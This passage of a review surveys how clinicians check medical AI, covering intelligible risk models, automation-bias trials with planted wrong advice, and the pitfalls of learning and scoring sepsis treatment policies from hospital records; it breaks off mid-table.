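A false pattern can pass review because it looks plausible. Suppose heart failure would add 1.0 to a patient's log odds of death without treatment, but good care has reduced the recorded effect to 0.3. The curve still shows heart failure as dangerous, so a reviewer is likely to approve it, even though the model greatly understates the risk of withholding care. The asthma pattern stood out only because treatment had apparently made asthma seem to lower risk instead of raising it.

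The Münster team noticed that its members tended to come up with explanations without clear evidence, and that they relied more on the model when a curve was hard to interpret. Hegselmann and colleagues expect another team would have removed different terms. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a loan model. Most thought one odd curve made sense, but some of them changed it anyway and others left it alone.

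An unexpected pattern can also be true. Wang and colleagues raised the predicted risk of pneumonia patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients, though they acknowledged that people who live that long may be unusually resilient. The edit reduced accuracy by only 0.0004, but it affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, so a mistake would hardly have shown in overall accuracy.

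Some models are too large to read in full. The readmission model that Caruana and colleagues fitted has 4,456 terms, which would take about 220 hours to review at the Münster team's pace. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's score. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission, largely because of 40 previous hospital stays. Sorting makes a single prediction readable but does not show a reviewer dangerous terms that affect other patients. The Münster team cut its model down before review, but the program that does this may discard features that would have exposed a problem.

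Reading a curve correctly does not establish a cause. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining the model with features added or removed would change the remaining curves, because correlated features share information. The jump at age 67 could come from retirement, from something the hospitals did not record or from chance.

### Measuring what expert review adds

A few studies have measured whether clinicians' judgments improve a model. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) used 24,508 cases from MIMIC, the Boston intensive care database. A program derived 126 rules from these cases, each describing a group of patients by a few features, such as age and blood urea. Fifteen clinicians rated each group's risk of death compared with the average, without seeing how many patients had died. This took about 41 minutes on average. The team then looked for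 the rules where the ratings differed most from the actual death rates.

One disagreement exposed a coding error. The database had given patients with breathing tubes the lowest possible coma score, as if they were deeply unconscious, because staff cannot fully test their responses. In a later version of the database, 19% of these patients died, compared with 28% of patients without a tube who really had low scores. Another disagreement arose because 54% of patients were missing a measure of blood oxygen, and the developers had filled in the average. The rules were using values near that average to identify patients with breathing tubes.

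The clinicians were sometimes wrong: they underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin and overestimated the danger of being over 80. Even so, removing the most disputed rules improved predictions for patients treated in later years, although it reduced accuracy on held-back patients from the original data. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made predictions worse.

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, found a much smaller benefit in two children's intensive care units. Twenty-five clinicians rated 46 rules for predicting whether a child would successfully come off a ventilator. Removing the three most disputed rules lowered the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.814 at the unit that supplied the training data and raised it from 0.791 to 0.799 at the other. The researchers consider this gain unlikely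 to matter clinically. It may also be somewhat overstated, because they compared seven versions of the model without separate data for choosing among them.

Their most disputed rule covered children who had been on a ventilator for 12 hours. Clinicians thought these children were among the most likely to come off it soon, but none in the training data did. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the 12-hour figure misled the clinicians. But 20% and 40% of such children in the two test groups came off successfully, so the rule was unreliable too.

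A more cautious approach is to remove a rule only when clinicians rate it poorly and it is also inaccurate. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* with 389 rules for predicting dangerous falls in blood pressure or oxygen. They deleted a rule only if all three experts gave it the lowest score and it ranked in the bottom third for accuracy. Fifteen clinicians then revised the remaining 180 rules.

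On MIMIC patients, the revised system had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of 0.53. The original random forest scored 0.48 at its best threshold. However, the median warning time fell from 40 minutes to 20. The team also retuned the rules' thresholds after the revision, so the gain may not be due entirely to the clinicians. Some of the researchers work for Mindray, which makes the monitors that supplied the training data.

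### Must a high-stakes model be intelligible?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build intelligible models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. HealthExec, covering a paper by Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues, reports that an explanation method fits a simpler function to approximate the opaque model, which still makes the predictions. A clinician could therefore approve the explanation and miss a fault in the model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and casts doubt on whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model.

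The results on tabular hospital data support Rudin's view, since additive models lost little or no accuracy in Pittsburgh and Münster. People may also understand these models better. *NODE-GAM* (2021) cites a comparison in which users answered questions more accurately with an additive model than with explanations added afterward.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London objects that medicine itself does not meet this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, with good reason, because it relieved pain. London therefore puts careful testing of a system's accuracy and reliability ahead of explanation. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues similarly argue that current explanation methods cannot show whether a particular prediction from an opaque model is right, and that thorough validation is a better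 safeguard.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help users understand a system. Because different explanations of the same model can conflict, *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2023) recommends examining several in sequence. Its user study suggested that this made people more accurate, but the participants were machine-learning experts, not clinicians. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

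The disagreement is largely about what counts as testing. Accuracy tests on existing records miss the asthma pattern, and a trial in which the model decided whom to send home might have exposed it only after some patients with both asthma and pneumonia had been sent home. Reading the model exposed the pattern without putting anyone at risk, which is a strong reason to prefer an intelligible model when it is about as accurate as an opaque one. The argument is weaker for scans, because no one can review a separate curve for every pixel. Rudin believes that intelligible models could replace opaque ones in some image tasks too, but developers would have to show this for each task.

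A direct comparison of clinician review and testing would help settle the matter. Researchers could plant false patterns in a set of models, some absurd and some plausible, and leave in some true patterns that look strange. Clinicians would review the models while a separate team tested them on patients from other hospitals. The researchers could then count the planted faults that each method found and the true patterns that reviewers wrongly removed. The studies in which clinicians rated rules come closest to this, but nobody knew in advance which rules were false. If reviewers caught many faults that testing missed, it would be worth accepting a somewhat less accurate model that clinicians can read. If they caught few, hospitals would do better to spend the clinicians' time on testing.

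## Clinicians judging single recommendations

A clinician on the ward usually sees one score or one suggested treatment and cannot inspect the model behind it. Hospitals rely on the clinician to reject wrong outputs. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, weakens this safeguard. Clinicians may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a sick patient because no alert appeared. Researchers usually measure automation bias by planting wrong recommendations in case descriptions and counting how many clinicians follow them. This method cannot measure how staff behave when an alert should have appeared but didn't.

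### A deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

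Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

| Help given | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | 77.4% |
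| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (95% interval, 7.2 to 15.5). Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, and the interval for that gain (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. Some heatmaps highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age rather than pneumonia. A clinician who understood this could have worked out that the model was responding to the patient's age. But two-thirds of the participants did not know that patient demographics could bias AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

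These clinicians worked from written cases, so they could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. Half of the predictions they saw came from a biased model, but that was only three cases, which gave them little opportunity to notice a pattern. On a real ward they would have more ways to catch a biased prediction but less time to look for it.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the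 six recommendations.

About 70% of each group chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose chatbot made errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the adjusted gap in those cases was about 28 points. The trial was small, and no hospital would knowingly use a chatbot that is seriously wrong half the time.

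Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, not of automation in particular. The trial cannot rule this out, because no participant received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

Other experiments partly support the reply. For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues had people write all the advice but labeled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made doctors in that study significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. The test used only eight cases and a sample skewed toward less experienced doctors.

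Doctors and software can also make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who saw the AI's suggestions with doctors who did not. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its diagnosis made the same one in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for doctors who did not (P = 0.09). On those figures, about 70% of the matching errors would have occurred without the AI, presumably because the same cases are hard for both. The 16.5-point difference between the groups could be due to chance.

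Some evidence also suggests that the source of a recommendation affects how people judge it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the errors if they had a favorable attitude toward AI, or if a correction took extra effort. But *Source-Dependent Deference* cites research in which people penalized a machine more heavily than a human expert for the same error rate.

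Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are therefore probably right that much of the gap would have appeared whoever gave the advice. That does not make clinician review a better safeguard, because the doctors followed the errors in either case. A model can also repeat one error for every similar patient in every hospital that uses it, whereas a colleague's mistake usually affects one patient. Their point matters more for the choice of remedy, because if wrong information is harmful from any source, warnings about AI will help less than a separate look at the patient.

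### Doctors who saw the outcomes

In practice, doctors find out what happens to many of their patients, which could teach them that a model is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI labeled half of the 60 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

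The labels were meaningless, since both groups had the same chance of recovery. The drug worked in the first experiment but had no effect in the second.

| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without drug | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, if labeled high sensitivity | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, if labeled low sensitivity | 56% | 37% |
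| Judged effectiveness, high sensitivity | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, low sensitivity | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

After 60 patients, the doctors still believed the drug worked better for patients the AI had labeled sensitive. They also believed the useless drug had a substantial effect. In the first experiment, the average doctor left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, 6 or 7 of whom would have recovered only with the drug.

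In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld the drug from only about 3 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, too few to show how such patients fared without it. Treatment masking hides the untreated risk in hospital records in much the same way. But in the experiment, the average doctor also treated about 17 "low sensitivity" patients, who recovered as often as the treated "high sensitivity" patients, which was enough evidence to cast doubt on the labels.

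Doctors' views of the AI's reliability and their attitudes toward AI in general did not significantly affect treatment in the first experiment, the only one that measured them. Vinas and colleagues recruited participants through a survey website and relied on their word that they were doctors. They acknowledge that trusting the label was a reasonable starting point when nothing else was known about the disease. No group received labels from a human source, so the objection of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu applies to these experiments too.

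### Experience helps, but only partly

In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

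Experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions more often than beginners did, but they still incorrectly rated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that includes 13 studies comparing right with wrong advice, also reports that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

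Specialists working in their own field sometimes do much better. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall, and less on wrong advice than on right advice. (These are not the 223 doctors in the Vinas experiments.) In the paper's own pilot, where most participants were nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. That result matters for sepsis alerts, which often go to a nurse first.

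### The balance between right and wrong advice

A clinician who never followed wrong advice could still use a model poorly by rejecting correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though the model alone did much better than the doctors. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes an argument that supervision by doctors may sometimes lower accuracy. People distrusted algorithms in about 75% of the studies on algorithmic advice, and experts distrusted them most.

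Clinicians can trust some wrong outputs while distrusting some right ones. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors trusted 24% of the wrong outputs from an AI agent and distrusted 5% of the right ones. For a version of the model without agent functions, the figures were 27% and 53%.

When an AI's advice is usually right, following it can correct far more errors than it causes. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Across 1,300 readings, they corrected 384 errors and replaced 46 right answers with wrong ones. The AI had agreed with the original answer in 33 of the 46, so wrong advice can explain at most 13.

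A less accurate model gives a less favorable balance of corrections to new errors. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI made substantial errors on about half of the images. One type of DNA test requires 25% tumor cells, so it mattered clinically whether an estimate fell above or below that level. In 67 of the 560 assisted readings, the expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, correcting an error in 29 readings and making a new one in 38.

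The experts' estimates nonetheless moved closer to the truth on average, from about 13.6 percentage points away to 11.7 when they had no time limit. An AI can therefore improve estimates in general while pushing some across a threshold that decides treatment. Some of the 67 switches might have happened without the AI, because people's estimates vary between sittings and Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task unaided.

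The net effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If p is the share of patients for whom it is wrong, g the gain in accuracy when it is right and l the loss when it is wrong, then

net change = (1 − p)·g − p·l

and the gains and losses cancel out when p = g/(g + l). In the Jabbour experiment without heatmaps, g was 2.9 points and l was 11.3, so the break-even point is 2.9/14.2, or about 20%. With heatmaps, it is about 33%. The ordinary model in that study also made some mistakes, so p here is the share of patients affected by the planted bias, not the model's total error rate.

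If the bias affected 10% of patients, overall accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points. A hospital that checked only the average would conclude that the model was helping, although accuracy for the affected patients would be 11.3 points lower. Pneumonia patients with asthma would be such a group if a model had learned the asthma pattern. The formula also counts all diagnostic errors equally, even though some are much more dangerous than others.

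### Keeping the clinician's judgment independent

A simple way to protect a clinician's judgment is to ask for it before showing the model's. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, randomly assigned 153 primary care doctors to see an AI's suggestion either before or after making their own diagnosis from skin images. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it first did worse than those who made their own diagnosis first.

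The doctors in this experiment otherwise benefited from AI and generally resisted its errors. Medical students given the same task deferred more to wrong advice, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. But without AI, the doctors' first choice was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so the experiment was a weak test of whether they would abandon a correct answer.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, which tested a customized GPT-4 with 70 US doctors diagnosing written cases. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own assessment before consulting the AI and 85% when the AI went first. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders, but scores for the final diagnosis and next steps were 8.9% higher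 when the AI went first (95% interval, 1.1% to 16%).

The AI's accuracy can explain the difference between the two studies. Everett's model scored 87% on its own, so doctors who deferred to it usually gained. Xu and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong, which is where an independent first opinion is useful. A hospital that shows doctors the AI's recommendation first may get better results on average but catch fewer of the AI's errors. In critical care, some of those errors are irreversible, which is a good argument for accepting slightly worse average results to catch more of them.

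If the doctor gives a view first and the software has access to it, the software may repeat it. In a sample of 58 cases from the Everett trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. The software should produce its answer without access to the doctor's, and keep it hidden until the doctor has committed to an answer.

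Software can also draw attention to disagreement. The customized GPT-4 listed where its conclusions differed from the doctor's and commented on each diagnosis. Both AI groups had this feature, so the trial cannot show how much it contributed. Among doctors who assessed cases before consulting the AI, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in a trial posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light color. The rating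 was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval, 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point gap in the 2025 trial, although the trials used different chatbots and are not strictly comparable. Because one group saw both warnings and the other saw neither, the trial cannot separate the effect of the colors from that of the benchmark figure.

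The colors may also work better against planted errors than against natural ones. Researchers inserted these errors by hand, so the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. A language model's own mistakes may come from text that the other models also trained on, in which case all three could approve a wrong answer. A harder test would use the chatbot's own errors.

The wording of an accuracy figure also affects how often people make errors when an AI's advice is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. On the kind of image where its advice was wrong, people told it was "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told it was "80% correct" and 29% for those given no information. The "20% wrong" warning did not reduce accuracy when the AI was right. The task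 was artificial, but a hospital could reword a notice at almost no cost.

### Time to check

Independent review takes time. In the Everett trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the doctor went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that was not significant. After the team excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. On a ward with 20 recommendations to check per shift, an extra 92 seconds each would add about half an hour of work.

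Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving the pathology experts a 10-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong advice overturned a right answer equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 readings. But the final estimates in those readings were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The experts also gave more weight to the AI under time pressure. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on their own earlier figure fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

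A countdown only crudely imitates the pressure of a busy unit, which comes from other patients. Nineteen cases per condition is too few to detect a modest change in the error rate. The experiments varied time pressure and the order of advice but not the number of staff, so the case for extra staffing is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a hospital cannot expect much from asking nurses to check every alert if it doesn't give them time to do so.

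### Alert fatigue and loss of skill

Too many poor alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which staff begin to ignore warnings, including correct ones. This is the opposite of automation bias. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a tool in live use at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians reported losing confidence in the tool when its responses did not fit the case, and they ignored many recommendations that would have helped. The cause in this study was the poor quality of the responses, and the study does not show how many false alerts intensive care staff would tolerate.

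Real use does not always produce automation bias, either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received chatbot-prepared material with those of doctors who had not. A classification program could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the material. But the material contained no planted errors, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have caught one.

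Regular use of AI may also weaken the skill clinicians need to review its output. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of proficiency among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. The same could happen to doctors who read X-rays or recognize sepsis with a model's help, though the colonoscopy evidence does not establish this. Young doctors could be affected most because they might never gain the experience that partly protected the senior radiologists in the mammography experiment.

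A hospital could track clinicians' unaided accuracy over the years by asking them to assess a small random sample of cases without the model. In intensive care, it could use recordings of past patients so that no current patient goes without an alert.

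## Models that recommend treatments

Some models recommend an action, such as a drug dose, instead of predicting a diagnosis or a risk. Developers often build them with reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the sequence of actions that produces the largest total reward. The result is a treatment policy, a rule for choosing a treatment based on the patient's state. Developers can't let a program experiment on intensive care patients, so they derive the policy from records of what doctors did. The policy may therefore recommend a course of treatment that few or no patients have ever had.

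### Learning a policy from records

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built it from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC, the Boston intensive care database. They divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups, called states, with similar measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible dose combinations.

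The program then counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each dose. Survival for 90 days earned 100 points and death cost 100. The value of dose a in state s is

Q(s, a) = γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

P is the share of patients who moved to state s′, V is the value of that state, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later outcomes count slightly less. If 60% of patients survive after a certain dose, 10% die and 30% move to a state worth 20 points, then with γ at 0.99 the dose is worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 20), or about 55. The program calculates these values, switches each state to its highest-valued dose, and repeats both steps until no switch raises any state's value.

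The training records contain an average of only about ten examples of each of the 18,750 combinations of state and dose. The choice of states also affects the policy. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a sepsis policy from MIMIC with 100 states, then repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, co-wrote the paper.

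### Scoring a policy nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared under a new policy from the records of patients treated in other ways. Most methods rely on importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whom doctors happened to treat as the policy would have:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ

wₙ = product over all steps t of [ πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ) ]

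N is the number of patients, and Rₙ is the outcome of patient n. At each step, πₑ is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient received, and π_b is the probability that doctors would choose it. If the policy always picks a single dose for each state, πₑ is 1 when that dose matches the one the patient received and 0 otherwise, so one mismatch gives the patient a weight of zero.

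Suppose doctors had a 50% chance of choosing the policy's dose at each of 10 steps. Only about 1 patient in 1,024 would receive the policy's dose at every step, so 10,000 records would leave about 10 patients, each with a weight of 1,024. If 2 of the 10 died, the estimated death rate would be 20%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If 12 patients happened to match and 11 survived, it would estimate survival at 113%. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N, which gives 11 out of 12, or 92%. Dividing this way introduces some bias, and the estimate still comes from 12 patients.

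Gottesman and colleagues found the same shortage in real data. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for the whole group. Only 167 patients had a weight above zero even under a policy that copied the doctors' most common choice in every state.

Developers can instead build a simulator from the same records, using every patient, and test the policy in it. In the experiments by Gottesman and colleagues, this approach gave the learned policy a score of about 70, but with stays of the usual length, even a policy that prevented every death would have scored only about 50. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of such simulators, warns that an inaccurate simulator can amplify bias.

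### How withholding treatment can look best

One of the weighted methods Gottesman and colleagues tried gave its highest score to a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. The only patients whose care matched that policy were those who had needed neither treatment, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

Hidden severity can cause the same error within a single state. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts, but half look gray and clammy. Doctors can see this, but the program has only the charts. Suppose also that a vasopressor helps both groups.

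| Appearance | Patients | Share treated | Risk of death if treated | Risk of death if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and clammy | 500 | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Well | 500 | 10% | 8% | 10% |

Of the 500 patients who received the drug, 184 died (36.8%). Of the 500 who did not, 75 died (15%). A program that has only the charts will learn to withhold the drug, and importance sampling will support that choice. Because doctors left half of the patients untreated, importance sampling counts each untreated patient twice and estimates a death rate of 15% under the new policy, compared with 25.9% under the doctors' care. If a hospital actually withheld the drug from all 1,000 patients, 35% would die.

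The sickest patients are at particular risk from this kind of error because doctors treat nearly all of them. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Many of these patients had died despite aggressive treatment, and there were almost no untreated patients for comparison, so the program gave a higher value to minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried.

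A policy can also overtreat if its developers give it too few options. When intubation (inserting a breathing tube) was the only treatment the program could recommend, it did so noticeably more often than doctors did. The excess disappeared once the program could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions from a second American database. On a scale from −100 to 100, weighted importance sampling gave its policy a median value of 84.5 and the doctors' care 56.9. On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommended ones, and the researchers concluded that the system could improve patient outcomes.

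Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched a model's recommendations is weak evidence that the recommendations are good. Gottesman and colleagues graphed mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended, for a policy they had trained, a random policy and a policy of never treating. Mortality was lowest near the recommended dose for all three, and the vasopressor graphs were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to be right.

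In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a policy of never treating had scored higher than the doctors in most of the developers' 500 versions of the model. They re-created the method with 5,366 MIMIC patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during several hours when mean blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg. They argued that the scoring leaves out the hardest cases, because a patient's death does not count against a policy that would have chosen a different dose.

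The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the never-treat score reflected only the healthiest patients, but said their own policy could not have benefited in the same way because it gave more vasopressors than doctors did. They also objected that the critics had used a different model and singled out one patient. The AI Clinician could choose only doses that doctors had used fairly often, and in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose. The developers described the system as "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses.

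The re-created model does provide little evidence about the original, and the scoring excludes survivors as well as patients who died. But the developers' explanation of the never-treat result supports the critics' main point, that this way of scoring can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care. Five percent is also a low threshold. If doctors chose the policy's dose 5% of the time at each of three steps, only 1 patient in 8,000 would match all three.

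### The 2025 vasopressin study

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the much narrower decision of when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Their program chose each hour whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

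The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, compared with the 31% who received it. It would have started the drug at a lower median dose of norepinephrine, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81; 95% interval, 0.73 to 0.91).

The team adjusted for many recorded differences between patients and calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result:

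E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio, here about 1.11, the square root of 1/0.81 (a standard approximation when deaths are common). E is then 1.46. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both following the rule and surviving, by a risk ratio of about 1.46 each. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest one possible factor, which is that doctors who start vasopressin early may also monitor their patients more closely.

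The result also depended on the developers' settings. With γ at 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval (0.79 to 1.11) included 1, which means no effect. The association was not significant with two-hour blocks or with equal weights for the parts of the reward, which included blood pressure and lactate as well as survival. Each setting produces a different rule, so these results don't disprove the original one, but they make it harder to trust.

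*ABC'S of AI*, a framework that helps clinicians read such studies, notes that randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found at most a small reduction in deaths (relative risk 0.95; 95% interval, 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials did not test the learned rule's timing, so the rule could still be better than usual care. Kalimouttou and colleagues say randomized trials should come before bedside use.

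### Tests with doctors and patients

Some of the AI Clinician's developers worked to make it safer in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which defined four dangerous treatment situations and used them to restrict the doses the program could recommend. In MIMIC records, the original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of the four situations. Such restrictions are useful but prevent only the errors that experts have thought of.

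*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different model with practicing doctors. The model finds the 100 cases in MIMIC most similar to the patient's and recommends whichever of 12 treatment plans had the lowest death rate among them. If those cases were spread evenly, each plan would have about eight. A plan with a true death rate of 25% would still have a 10% chance of showing no deaths among eight patients.

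In an off-policy evaluation on 6,928 new patients, the model scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors (95% interval, 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower than they did. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the model did significantly worse in this group than in other patients.

The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult cases each. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment, and the team counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

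| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Expected if doctors always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
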